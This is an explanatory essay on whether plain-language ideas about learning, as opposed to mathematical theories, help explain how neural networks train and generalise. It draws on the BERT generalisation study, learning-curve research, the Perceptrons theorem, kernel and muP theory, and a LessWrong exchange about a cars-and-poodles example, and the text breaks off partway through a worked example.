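# Can informal ideas about learning help us understand neural networks?

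## What the question is, and what one needs to know to follow it

Neural networks are the computer programs behind today's chatbots, image generators and translation tools. Engineers train these programs instead of writing out what they should do in each situation. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the program to improve its outputs on a large stock of examples. People had ideas about learning long before they had neural networks, and most of these ideas are short and plain, such as "practise the easy things first", "reward what you want repeated" and "learn from surprise". The question is whether such ideas can help us understand neural networks, or whether they are useless until someone turns them into mathematics.

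A neural network is mathematical, and a researcher can write down the rule for every step of its training and record every number along the way. Yet nobody can work out from the rule what a large network will have learned by the end. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue for a physics-like theory of training, which they call learning mechanics. They stress that "Nothing about the learning process is hidden" and attribute the difficulty to complexity, since each step is simple but acts on an enormous set of numbers at once and depends on the step before. They also concede that engineers still train networks by methods found largely through trial and error. To decide what to try, people often rely on informal ideas, expressed in words.

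### A network with one weight

A neural network is a function that takes in numbers and produces other numbers. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed operation to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. Once the network's layout is fixed, the weights determine its output for any input. The units are often called neurons, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey written by more than 100 experts, describes their likeness to brain cells as loose.

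Training a network usually means using gradient descent to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on given data. Google's *Linear regression*, a page from its machine learning course, describes gradient descent as a loop. The program calculates the loss with the current weights, finds the direction in which the loss falls, moves the weights a small amount that way, and repeats until the loss stops falling.

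The smallest example has one weight, w, and an output of w times the input. Suppose the only training example is an input of 2 with a right answer of 6, and w starts at 1. The output is 2, which misses by 4. Take the loss to be the square of the miss, so 16. The slope of the loss, meaning how fast it changes as w changes, is 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16. A negative slope means that raising w lowers the loss. How far to move depends on the learning rate, a small number that the engineer picks, here 0.05:

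new w = old w − learning rate × slope = 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8

The output is now 3.6 and the loss has dropped from 16 to 5.76. A second step takes w to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07. The right value of w is 3, and the distance to it goes from 2 to 1.2 to 0.72, shrinking by 40% each time. After t steps, w equals 3 − 2 × 0.6ᵗ, so we can predict how the training will go without running it.

A large network follows the same rule, with one slope for each of its millions or billions of weights, but there is no longer a formula for the outcome. The slope for each weight depends on the current values of many others, and the fixed operations between layers complicate the relation further. Google's page explains that a linear model, such as the one above, has a bowl-shaped loss, so gradient descent ends at the bottom. The loss of a layered network is generally not a single bowl, and where training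 ends can depend on where it began.

### What the recipe leaves open

Generalisation is how a trained network behaves on inputs outside its training examples. It matters because a network that gave right answers only for those examples would be of little use. Networks trained in the same way can generalise very differently. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same BERT weights and saw the same examples. They differed only in the random starting weights of a small final layer and the order in which they saw the examples.

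On new sentences of the familiar kind, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on pairs of sentences in which the subject and object swap places. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." On these pairs the copies scored anywhere from 0% to 66.2%, while random guessing would score 50%. The lowest scorers behaved as if two sentences with the same words always imply each other, a problem that their scores on the ordinary test had not revealed.

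More recent work has found the same kind of luck in other skills. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. They repeated the training with hundreds of random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in each run. At many network sizes, the results fell into two clusters, networks that could add the 40-digit numbers and networks that mostly could not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with network size, even where a single series of runs seemed to show a sudden leap.

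*PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 language model training runs to five existing ones, across five model sizes, and found that training was highly consistent from seed to seed, with a few outliers. Those models are tiny by current standards, at 14 to 410 million weights. The results are broadly compatible with the earlier findings, because the broad course of training can be steady while a particular skill, tested on unusual inputs, depends on the seed. For such a skill, anyone who knows only the training recipe can at best estimate probabilities, whether they reason in words or in equations.

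Researchers can also look inside a network. A feature is a property of the input that the network has come to represent internally. In a network for images, early layers may pick out edges, and later layers combine these into wheels or faces. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes a car detector that draws on wheel detectors responding to the area below it. Anthropic's researchers had by then found over 30 million features in one mid-sized model, and Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. "Feature" is one of the most useful words in the study of networks, but it is still informal. Researchers count and name features without agreeing on exactly what one is, and Simon and colleagues list a formal definition among the field's open problems.

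Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, they train a model to predict a very large body of text, which takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as medical reports or model answers to questions. Developers may add reinforcement learning, which makes actions followed by a higher reward score more likely. They choose the text, the examples and the scoring, but not the features. Amodei, borrowing a phrase from his colleague Chris Olah, describes such systems as "grown more than they are built".

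### Practice makes perfect, in words and as a curve

An informal idea about learning is a claim in ordinary words, such as "practice makes perfect". A formalisation fixes the idea's meaning by stating it as equations or runnable code, so that anyone can compute what follows from it. Psychologists have spent decades formalising the idea that practice improves performance.

The proverb does rule something out. If people got no better with practice, it would be false. But it leaves open how fast they improve, whether the gains shrink, and where improvement stops. Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Refining the Law of Practice*, compare two equations that answer these questions for the time a person needs to complete a task after N rounds of practice:

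power curve: time = a + b × N^(−r)

exponential curve: time = a + b × e^(−rN)

In both, a is the best time the person will ever reach, b is how much there is to gain, and r is the rate of learning. On an exponential curve, the person makes a constant share of the remaining gain in each round. *Playing off the curve*, a study of chess ratings, gives the example of players who each year gain about 20% of the points they have yet to gain. On a power curve, that share keeps falling, as if the person were becoming less able to learn.

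The difference can be substantial. Suppose a task takes 10 seconds on the first try and can never take less than 2, and both curves predict 6 seconds for the second try. On an exponential curve, the remaining 4 seconds of possible gain halve with every further try, so the eighth try takes about 2.1 seconds. On a power curve with r equal to 1, they halve only when the number of tries doubles, so the eighth try takes 3 seconds. Two people who believe the proverb and agree about the first two tries could therefore differ by nearly a second on the eighth. An idea is underspecified when it is compatible with several formalisations that predict different things.

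Equations let psychologists discover that they had been wrong about the shape of learning curves. In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom found that the power curve fitted better in all 15 data sets they examined, and it came to be known as a law. But they had averaged over people, and an average of many exponential curves can look like a power curve, because fast learners stop improving early and only slow learners still pull the average down late in practice. When Heathcote and colleagues fitted each person separately in 2000, the exponential curve fitted better in most cases. Evans and colleagues then added a fourth number to account for a slow start, and this delayed exponential fitted best in a clear majority of the tasks they studied.

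Evidence from individuals favours the exponential family, but the question is not quite settled. *Assessing the functions underlying learning using by-trial and by-participant models*, a 2021 study of visual learning, found no support for power curves. They remain in use although the case for them has weakened, and *Impaired instance acquisition as a cause of the comorbidity of learning disorders* fitted one to its participants' data in 2025.

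The one-weight network above also follows an exponential curve, because each step removes 40% of the remaining distance. We can therefore derive an exact version of "practice makes perfect" for this network from its training rule, though this doesn't make the network a model of a person. Nobody has a derivation that covers everything a large network learns.

### What it takes to understand a network

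Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that someone who can see every weight in a trained network has a complete description of it but still does not understand it. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, its knowledge is stored in millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording say nobody can explain how it tells a cat from a dog beyond pointing at those weights.

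Their explanation is that some knowledge can't be compressed into a few rules. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found such a list for Go, though people have long tried. Everyday knowledge is more like Go. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, and one famous song has red ones. These facts don't follow from any principle, so a network that deals with balloons has to store them. On this view, people can instead understand the recipe: the layout of the network, the loss and the learning rule. Someone who knows the recipe can vary it to build something new, but the weights alone are of little use except to run the network on the task it already performs.

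This is a good test of understanding because it depends on what a person can do with a description. But knowing the recipe is not enough to pass it for every purpose. The 100 copies of BERT shared the same recipe, so nobody could have used it to predict which copies would fail on the doctor and lawyer example.

The trained network is a little more readable than it looked in 2019. Amodei describes a chain of features inside a language model that leads from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Anthropic's researchers also amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. People can describe these features in a few words and use the descriptions to intervene in the model, but the descriptions cover a very small part of what it does.

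Lillicrap and Kording doubted that a compact description at this intermediate level could do what the whole system does. Physicists can sum up a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable, but each brain cell may have its own history. This is a fair objection to any summary meant to replace the network. It is weaker against a summary that answers one question, which is all Simon and colleagues ask for. They expect research at several levels, which they compare to physics, biology and psychology, and they want a theory that gives up detail for insight. Understanding in this sense comes in pieces, and an English sentence might supply a piece as well as an equation does, if someone can use it.

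### Four things an idea can contribute

An idea about learning can be useful in several ways, and people can easily assume that an idea that is useful in one way is also useful in another.

An informal idea about learning can suggest a method or an experiment. For example, a coach who believes in practice might add training sessions, and the players might improve. The idea was then useful, but the improvement is only weak evidence that it is true, since the players may have improved for some other reason.

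An idea can predict a result only if someone can say beforehand what it rules out. The curves are much easier to prove wrong than the proverb, because they predict the amount of change and the proverb predicts only its direction.

It can explain a result, which means giving its cause. One explanation of the practice effect, the psychologist Gordon Logan's instance theory, is that every attempt leaves a memory, and whichever memory comes to mind fastest determines the response. More attempts leave more memories, so one of them comes to mind sooner. Logan's theory implies a power curve, so the evidence for exponential curves counts against his explanation, but the prediction that people speed up with practice still holds.

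Finally, an idea can help researchers decide what to measure. The doctor-and-lawyer test came from a suspicion that a network might treat a statement as implying any other statement made from the same words. This suspicion didn't come from a theory of training, but it was precise enough for researchers to write examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Those examples revealed differences between the 100 copies that the standard test had missed.

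## The arguments for mathematics first and for plain words

McCoy and colleagues' suspicion about shared words was precise enough to test, but much talk about learning is not. Researchers have complained about this since the first learning machines, and some conclude that an idea is worth little until someone states it mathematically. Others reply that people need plain words to decide what to study.

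### An early complaint and a theorem

Minsky and Papert wrote one of the harshest versions of the complaint in *Perceptrons* (1969). The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt pioneered, is an early kind of neural network. It runs many small tests on a picture, multiplies each result by a weight, adds up the products, and answers yes if the sum exceeds a threshold. Books, articles and reports had promoted perceptrons as "learning" machines, and Minsky and Papert judged most of this writing "without scientific value".

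Minsky and Papert applied the phrase to a particular body of writing and were kinder to informal ideas in general. In the same paragraph they defended the romantic beginnings of their field, and they thought the solemn experts who had complained about exaggerated claims were more in the wrong than the enthusiasts. They also granted that loose distinctions, such as "local" versus "global", have real content. But nobody had captured that content in a precise theory, and common beliefs about computing often turned out to be "drastically wrong" when Minsky and Papert examined them carefully.

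Minsky and Papert's treatment of the word "local" is a good example of what they wanted. Roughly, a property of a figure is local if someone can check it by looking at small parts. A figure is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so we can test for convexity by looking at three points at a time, two in the figure and one between them. Being connected, meaning all in one piece, is a different kind of property. Minsky and Papert proved that if each of a perceptron's tests covers only a small patch of the picture, the perceptron cannot correctly tell, for every figure, whether it is connected.

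We can see why with a figure made of three long parallel bars. At each end, a short link joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom bar. If both links go to the same outer bar, the other one is loose. If one goes up and the other down, the figure is in one piece.

Suppose both links go up and the perceptron's sum is 2 below the threshold, so that it correctly outputs "not connected". Turning only the left link down connects the figure, so it must add more than 2 to the sum, say 3. The same is true of turning only the right link down. The bars are so long that no single test covers both ends, so turning both links down adds 3 + 3. This puts the sum 4 above the threshold, and the perceptron outputs "connected" although the top bar is now loose. Other numbers lead to the same contradiction, so no weights work and training cannot help.

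Minsky and Papert also found that "local" had two exact meanings. A test might cover only a few points or only a small area. The version about area proved less interesting, though they remarked that one might have expected the opposite. The theorem covers only small tests that feed directly into one weighted sum. A network with more layers can combine the results of small tests before it produces an output.

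### Keeping score

In *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, gives a general reason to prefer precise theories. The essay begins with a fable about a teacher who shows her physics students a metal plate beside a hot radiator. The side near the radiator is cool and the far side is warm. The students suggest air currents or odd patterns in the metal, but the teacher had turned the plate around before they came in. "Air currents" sounded like an explanation only because the students had never worked out what air currents would do. With the equation for heat flow and some measurements, they might have discovered that someone had turned the plate.

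Yudkowsky then explains how to score a theory. Before an experiment, the theory's supporter divides 100% of probability among the possible outcomes. The score is the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurs, so scores are negative and a score nearer zero is better. Because scores are logarithms, the scores for two predictions in a row add up to the score for predicting both together. People also get the best average score by stating the probabilities they really believe.

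Take an experiment with ten possible outcomes. A vague theory gives each of them a probability of 0.1. A sharp theory gives 0.7 to one outcome and divides the other 0.3 equally among the remaining nine. In bits, which means using logarithms to base 2, the scores are:

vague theory, whatever happens: log₂ 0.1 = −3.3

sharp theory, if its favoured outcome occurs: log₂ 0.7 = −0.5

sharp theory, if another outcome occurs: log₂ (0.3 ÷ 9) = −4.9

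The sharp theory gains 2.8 bits on the vague one when it is right and loses 1.6 when it is wrong. It will score higher in the long run if its favoured outcome occurs more than about 36% of the time. Someone who can explain any of the ten outcomes after the fact may feel as if the theory had given each a probability of 0.7, but those probabilities would add up to 7 instead of 1.

The same arithmetic can favour a vague theory. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an experiment produces a number from 0 to 99. A precise theory assigns a 90% probability to 51, and a vague theory assigns 90% to the fifties, or 9% to each number from 50 to 59. A result of 51 favours the precise theory by ten to one. But if three experiments give 52, 51 and 58, the vague theory assigns that series a probability of roughly one in a thousand, and the precise theory assigns it about one in a million, which is no better than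 a blind guess among all hundred numbers.

The scoring rule doesn't require equations. "This copy of BERT will get most of the swapped sentences wrong" is a precise prediction in plain English, while an equation with enough adjustable numbers can fit almost any curve. Yudkowsky's argument is about committing to a prediction, and mathematics helps because it makes the prediction harder to change afterwards.

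### Psychologists on verbal theories

Many informal ideas about learning come from psychology, where researchers have argued for decades about theories stated only in words. *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (Meehl, 1967) points out that better measurement makes a theory's test harder to pass in physics but easier in psychology. A physicist's theory predicts a value, and a more accurate instrument can detect smaller errors in that prediction. A psychologist's theory often predicts only that one group will score higher than another. Almost any two groups differ slightly, so accurate enough measurement will reveal a difference, and about half the time it will be in the predicted direction even if the theory is worthless. Under Yudkowsky's score, a correct prediction of direction gains at most one bit over a coin toss.

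Verbal theories can also fail to imply what their supporters think they imply. *Invisible Hands and Fine Calipers* (Robinaugh et al., 2021) discusses the theory that panic attacks come from a vicious circle: bodily arousal makes a person feel threatened, and feeling threatened increases the arousal. The theory doesn't specify how strong each effect is. If each trip around the circle halves the arousal, a jolt of 1 becomes 0.5, then 0.25, and fades away. If each trip multiplies the arousal by 1.5, the jolt becomes 1.5, then 2.25, and grows without end. Neither version produces an attack that builds up, peaks and passes, so the theory needs another part, and people may not notice this until they try to compute what happens.

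Guest and Martin (2021) give a more everyday example in *How Computational Modeling Can Force Theory Building in Psychological Science*. Many people would think they had gained if they got two 12-inch pizzas in place of one 18-inch pizza. But the formula for the area of a circle gives 226 square inches for the two pizzas and 254 for the one. People know what a pizza is and want more of it, yet their intuition is still wrong until they write down the calculation.

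A formal model does not have to be realistic to help in this way. In *Models Are Stupid, and We Need More of Them*, Paul Smaldino (2017) defends models that leave out nearly everything, arguing that ordinary language is imprecise and that people are bad at working out what their assumptions imply. A simple model at least lets critics see the assumptions.

### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues want a theory of neural networks that makes the kind of numerical predictions Meehl admired in physics. They say this theory, learning mechanics, has to make unambiguous statements about quantities that experimenters can check. "No mechanics is a qualitative science", they write. They give five kinds of evidence that such a theory is emerging.

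Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, including deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear units. They can also study what happens as a network becomes infinitely large, much as physicists derive the gas laws for an infinite number of particles and still use them to describe a real tank of gas. Researchers have found other regularities by experiment. The best known are scaling laws, which describe how the loss on new data falls along a power curve as developers add data, computing power or weights. Nobody can yet reliably calculate the exponent in advance from the data and the layout of the network.

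Another such regularity concerns the size of a training step, and the network with one weight helps to explain it. The slope of its loss, (2w − 6)², changes by 8 for each unit of w, and this number is the curvature. Each training step multiplies the distance to the right answer by 1 − 8 × the learning rate, which is 0.6 for the learning rate of 0.05. At a learning rate of 0.25 the factor would be −1, so w would jump back and forth across the answer forever, and at a higher rate it would move further away with each step. Training is stable only while the curvature is below 2 divided by the learning rate.

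In a large network the curvature changes during training. In experiments that Simon and colleagues describe, researchers trained three kinds of network on small photographs, using all the examples at every step. The largest curvature rose until it reached about 2 divided by the learning rate, then stayed near that value. Nobody would have got that number from a proverb about taking small steps. Theorists can now explain much of why the curvature stops there, but they still lack a quantitative explanation of why it rises in realistic networks.

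The fourth kind of evidence concerns hyperparameters, the settings engineers choose before training. If engineers double both the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples used in each step) and halve the number of steps, training often follows nearly the same path. Finally, different networks can behave alike. Image generators with different layouts can produce almost identical pictures from the same random noise. Researchers have also found that the internal features of large models grow more similar as the models improve, though this result depends heavily on how they measure similarity.

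Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of internal features to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. They admit that a mechanics of learning will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. As an example, they note how hard it is to write down a function that tells dogs from cats using pixel values.

### What words are good for

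Michael Nielsen, who wrote an online textbook on neural networks, defends informal explanations in *On stories in neural networks*. His main example is dropout, a training method that switches off randomly chosen units at each step. A common explanation is that a unit then cannot rely on particular other units, so it has to learn features that are useful in many combinations. Nielsen concedes that the evidence for such stories, including many of his own, is often weak. But he treats each story as a challenge to find out which parts are true, and he notes that many researchers have tried to do so for dropout. He compares these researchers to early explorers, who made discoveries despite mistaken beliefs about geography.

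Nielsen defends stories mainly as a source of ideas for experiments, and he tells readers to keep track of how strong the evidence is. This defence works only if researchers do the experiments, so it doesn't cover explanations that people repeat but never test.

The 2024 blog post *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory* contains the sort of story Nielsen has in mind. It argues that gradient descent mostly finds structures it can build in small steps, each of which lowers the loss. Gradient descent is like a ball rolling downhill in a landscape with two equally deep craters, one of which has a valley leading down into it. The ball is much more likely to end up in the crater with the valley, even if the bottoms of the two craters look the same. So we cannot tell which solution training will find if we examine only the solutions.

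The post recommends starting from the phenomena to be explained and warns against clinging to an existing formalism. Its author is about 95% confident in a typical claim, but adds that talk of "structures" may soon be replaced by something better. The post cites a mathematical result for a simplified setting, in which the largest step needed to build up a yes-or-no function determines how hard the function is to learn. The weak point is that "step" has an exact meaning in that setting but not for a language model, so two people could accept the post's account and still disagree about what the model will learn.

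Mathematicians also rely on informal understanding. William Thurston (1994), in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, argued that their real task is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that producing proofs is only part of it. One of his examples is the derivative, the slope used in gradient descent. A person can think of it as a ratio of tiny changes, the steepness of a curve, a speed, or the straight line that appears when one looks at the curve under a stronger and stronger microscope. Thurston listed the formal definition as just one more way to think of it. He also recalled the computer proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map. He thought the proof was controversial because people wanted one they could understand, and that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem's truth.

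Thurston's argument is a good case for using words alongside mathematics, but it is less helpful to someone who has only the words. His ways of thinking about the derivative all agree because there is an exact definition to check them against, and most informal ideas about learning have no comparable definition.

The vision researcher David Marr offered a different defence in *Vision* (1982), which distinguished three levels of explanation: what a system computes and why, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. In his example, we can understand that a cash register adds prices, and why a shop needs addition, without knowing anything about its wheels or chips. Simon and colleagues compare their levels with Marr's, placing learning mechanics at the level of the physical parts and the psychology of models at the level of what the system computes.

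If Marr is right, a true claim about learning doesn't have to mention weights. The copies of BERT that failed the doctor-and-lawyer test all had different weights, but one English sentence described the mistake they shared.

But a claim can leave out the weights and still be mathematical. The addition in the cash register example is mathematics, and physicists measure the temperature and pressure of a gas in numbers. Marr's levels are a good answer to anyone who insists that every explanation start from the weights, but not to Meehl or Yudkowsky, who ask for precision at whatever level the theorist has chosen.

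### Exact results about the wrong network

Precision does not guarantee relevance either. Minsky and Papert themselves warned against "a mathematically elegant theory with no application to reality". Neural network theorists have since had to decide whether this describes one of their best results.

The result concerns very wide networks. Take a network with one middle layer of N units. Its output is the sum of the units' contributions, divided by √N. Theorists divide by √N because the sum of N random contributions, some positive and some negative, typically grows like √N, and they want the output at the start of training to have a sensible size. Because of this division, changing one weight changes the output only slightly, so each slope is about 1/√N. Gradient descent moves a weight in proportion to its slope, so each weight also moves by about 1/√N. When the weights all move in helpful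 directions, the change in the output is roughly:

N weights × slope of 1/√N × movement of 1/√N = 1

The output therefore changes by a useful amount even though the individual weights hardly move. With a million units, a typical weight moves by about a thousandth. As N grows towards infinity, the movement shrinks to zero, and each unit keeps responding to whatever its random starting weights made it respond to. Such a network can fit its training examples, but it can't develop a wheel detector it didn't start with.

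This makes the mathematics much easier. The slopes stay almost fixed, so the effect of training depends on a fixed measure of how closely two inputs are related, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018 as the neural tangent kernel. To compute it, one takes the slope of the output with respect to each weight at both inputs, multiplies the two slopes, and adds the products over all the weights. The result describes how much a training step on one input changes the output for the other. Training becomes a form of linear regression, so theorists can calculate the outcome and predict the error on new data.

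Ordinary networks do learn features, however, and the kernel theory often overestimates how many examples they need. A sceptic who had just reviewed the case for learning mechanics calls the kernel theory beautiful but "definitely not how neural networks learn" in a 2026 blog post, *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*.

Theorists found a better limit by dividing the output by N instead of √N. Each slope is then about 1/N, and a learning rate that grows with N makes up for this, so each weight moves by about 1. The output still changes by about N × 1/N × 1 = 1, but the weights now move far enough for the units to specialise. In plain English, both limits are "a very wide network", so a reader could miss that there are two kinds.

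The difference also appears in networks of ordinary size. In an experiment that Simon and colleagues repeated, a network with 200 units learned to imitate one with three. When the experimenters multiplied the larger network's output by a small number, its weights moved a long way and gathered around the directions of the smaller network's three units. With a multiplier 300 times larger, the loss still fell but the weights barely moved. Theorists call these two kinds of training "rich" and "lazy".

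The kernel theory was therefore wrong about most training, but it was explicit enough that theorists could see which assumption to change. It may also be approximately right about some training. Simon and colleagues mention recent evidence that fine-tuning a language model is close to lazy training, which would make sense if the model already has most of the features it needs.

Classical theories of generalisation had a different problem. They tried to guarantee that a network with few errors on its training examples would make few errors on new ones. The simplest guarantee, leaving out a small term for bad luck, looks like this:

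error on new data ≤ error on training data + √(ln(number of possible functions) ÷ (2 × number of examples))

The reasoning is that if a program chooses among only a few functions, it is unlikely to find a bad one that fits many examples by luck. But a network with a million weights, each stored as 32 binary digits, has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings. With 50,000 training examples, the last term comes to about 15. The theorem then guarantees only that the error rate is at most the training error plus about 1,500%, which is true of any network because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

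Theorists had subtler guarantees, which depended on how flexibly a network could fit arbitrary data. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang and colleagues (2016) gave training images random labels, so that a truck might be labelled a frog, and found that standard networks could still learn all 50,000 labels in one collection. Such a network could do no better than chance on new images, because the labels had no relation to the images. With the correct labels, a network of the same layout generalised well. Any measure of flexibility that depends only on the layout is the same for both networks, so it cannot explain why only one of them generalised.

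Many researchers now believe that training favours simple functions when these fit the data. This idea is still informal, and Simon and colleagues list formalising it as an open problem. Theorists have proposed several measures of simplicity and made the idea exact in special cases, but they have not found a general version. The field has therefore relied on the informal idea since the old guarantees failed.

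### A theory that engineers use

The study of wide networks did lead to a practical success. Engineers usually find a good learning rate by trying several, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. They would like to find the rate on a small model and reuse it on the large one, but with standard settings this fails because the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider.

Greg Yang and colleagues approached the problem by writing each hyperparameter as a base value multiplied by a power of the width:

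learning rate = base rate × widthᶜ

They then asked which exponents would keep training from stalling or blowing up as the width grew. With every workable choice, the features either stay frozen, as in the kernel theory, or change. Yang and colleagues recommended the exponents that let features change and named the scheme the maximal update parameterization, or muP. When they trained language models of different widths with muP, the best base rate stayed nearly constant, so engineers can choose it on a small model and use it on a large one.

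An informal rule such as "bigger networks need gentler steps" would have given the right direction for standard settings. But no one could have learned from it how much gentler the steps should be, or that a different scaling makes the problem almost disappear. In this case mathematics supplied a method, a prediction that engineers could check, and part of the explanation.

The explanation is incomplete, because the theory describes networks as their width approaches infinity. Real networks are much narrower, and Simon and colleagues say that the theory does not fully account for how well muP works on them. The method also does not predict what a network will learn. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory* calls muP perhaps the clearest application of modern theory and gives it as a reason for being less pessimistic than before, but still considers a theory of which features networks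 learn to be a long way off. The post traces the method back to rough calculations that engineers had long used to keep signals from growing or shrinking as they passed through a network, and that later theorists made exact.

### Bad stories and decorative equations

Both words and mathematics can make a paper seem to explain more than it does. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) describe these faults in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*. They write that researchers often present a guess as an explanation, and that later papers repeat it as fact. Their main example is the original account of batch normalisation, a popular training technique. They also criticise their own work, including Steinhardt's claim that data with many dimensions gives an attacker more room to fool a program, which he made without running any experiment on the effect of dimension.

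"Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" still allows researchers to guess. It praises the paper that introduced dropout for keeping a lengthy comparison between the method and sexual reproduction in a section called "Motivation", where readers could enjoy the analogy without mistaking it for a result.

They call the matching fault "mathiness", a term borrowed from the economist Paul Romer for mathematics that impresses readers without clarifying anything. The paper that introduced Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, included a theorem about losses shaped like a single bowl, although Adam was mainly of interest for neural networks, whose losses don't have that shape. Other researchers later found that the proof was wrong. Adam works anyway, and Simon and colleagues still list the reasons for its success among the field's open questions. Lipton recalls that early in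 his doctorate he was advised to put more equations in a paper because reviewers tend to take them as a sign of depth.

Names also cause confusion. Researchers have called techniques "curiosity" and "fear", and Lipton and Steinhardt object that such words bring in everyday meanings that nobody has argued for. A program with a "curiosity" score might do nothing that we would recognise as curious. Even "generalisation" can mean either success on new examples of the same kind as the training data or success in a different setting. The 100 copies of BERT did well in the first sense, but many did badly in the second.

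Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that writers ask whether they would rely on their own explanation to make a prediction or get a system working. An engineer who uses muP to set a learning rate relies on it in this way, and McCoy and colleagues relied on a plain sentence to choose their test examples. The theorem about Adam would have been little help to anyone training a network.

Like Minsky and Papert, Lipton and Steinhardt worry that strict standards could hold back new ideas. A breakthrough paper on image recognition combined several techniques without testing them separately, and some later turned out to be unnecessary. Lipton and Steinhardt accept that those expensive tests might not have been worth the delay. They would rather a researcher break their rules than withhold an idea.

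## An idea about cars and poodles, and the reply that it was not mathematics

On 12 September 2022, a poster called Q Home asked on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, *Can you force a neural network to keep generalizing?* Q Home, who disclaimed any expertise, wanted networks to form broader and broader concepts, perhaps eventually ones like ours. One commenter replied that the idea was not yet worth other people's time, because its English was too vague to turn into useful mathematics. Neither wrote down an equation, but the example they argued about is simple enough for us to write one.

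### Widening the wheel

Suppose a network sees only pictures of cars and poodles. Q Home thought that an ordinary network might learn what a wheel is, and then that cars have wheels and poodles don't. (Q Home knew that the real feature might not be a wheel.) If someone then showed the network a poodle on wheels, it would have to relearn everything.

Q Home proposed that the network should instead widen "wheel" to "anything like a circle", which also covers a poodle's round fur. It would then learn that a car's circles are separate and a poodle's are connected. A poodle on wheels would not fool this network, or the network would adapt quickly, because its old ideas would still be useful. The network could repeat the process by widening "connected", learning that a car's circles remain distinct even when they touch, while a poodle's merge. A car with more than four wheels would then not fool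 it either.

The post also suggested using DeepDream, a technique that runs a network "in reverse". A program changes the picture, rather than the network's weights, to raise the network's score for, say, "dog", so dogs' heads may appear in clouds. Q Home planned to train a network on cars and dogs, use it to make the cars more dog-like and the dogs more car-like, and then train it on both the old and the new pictures. Each further round would add another altered set. Q Home hoped that the network would learn, for example, that a real dog has one head and not ten melted together. Through Wikipedia, Q Home had found a paper that proposed training on "dreamed" pictures, but could not understand it and asked whether the idea was the same.

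### The reply

The commenter recommended introductory videos and suggested that Q Home program a few training algorithms from scratch. The commenter wrote that the story about the wheel was wrong because a network would learn all of those things "smoothly-ish in parallel". The commenter added that English usually "underspecifies the math by a fairly large margin", and that the mathematical versions of the idea they could see looked false, but did not say what those versions were.

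The commenter was not hostile to intuition and thought the idea might be fixable. The main argument was that people who work with vague ideas have limited attention and have to skip the unpromising ones, but vagueness makes those hard to identify.

Q Home answered with a thought experiment in which you suddenly see how your own brain learns, though not at the lowest level. Q Home argued that you would surely have gained information and could tell other people about possibilities they had missed, so people should be able to discuss what learning is without mathematics. Q Home added that if the idea was wrong, it must also be wrong as an idea about learning, and a critic should be able to explain why in words. Q Home also denied that "vague" was a meaningful criticism. An idea could be unclear or identical to another, but it was specific enough if people understood it and saw how it differed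 from others.

The thought experiment is sound, but it helps only someone who has made such an observation. Q Home cited personal experience and a philosophical idea about properties, which is much weaker evidence.

Q Home was right that a critic can object in plain words. For example, the rule that cars have separate circles and poodles have connected ones gives two answers for a poodle on wheels, which has separate circles underneath and connected ones in its fur. The prediction that the network won't be fooled "or quickly adapts" also covers two different results, and Q Home gave no probability for either, so nobody could score it.

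### Three ways to write it down

To see how much the English leaves open, describe each picture by two numbers. "Wheels" is 1 if the picture contains wheels and 0 if not, and "curls" does the same for curly fur. A car is (1, 0), a poodle is (0, 1), and a poodle on wheels, which the network never sees in training, is (1, 1). A very small network computes:

score = a × wheels + b × curls + c

A positive score means "car" and a negative score means "poodle", with training targets of +1 and −1. If all three weights start at zero, gradient descent ends at a = 1, b = −1 and c = 0. The network therefore uses the curls as well as the wheels, and the poodle on wheels scores 1 − 1 = 0, which is neither class.

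One way to make the two classes share a feature is to add a penalty to the loss:

penalty = λ × (a − b)²

The penalty discourages treating wheels and curls differently, and the number λ sets how strongly. This is a fairly literal way to widen "wheel" to "anything like a circle". If the rest of the loss is the sum of the two squared misses, training ends at a = 1 ÷ (1 + 2λ) and b = −a. An ordinary car then scores only 0.33 with λ = 1, and 0.05 with λ = 10. The poodle on wheels still scores 0, so the penalty has made ordinary cars harder to recognise without helping with the poodle.

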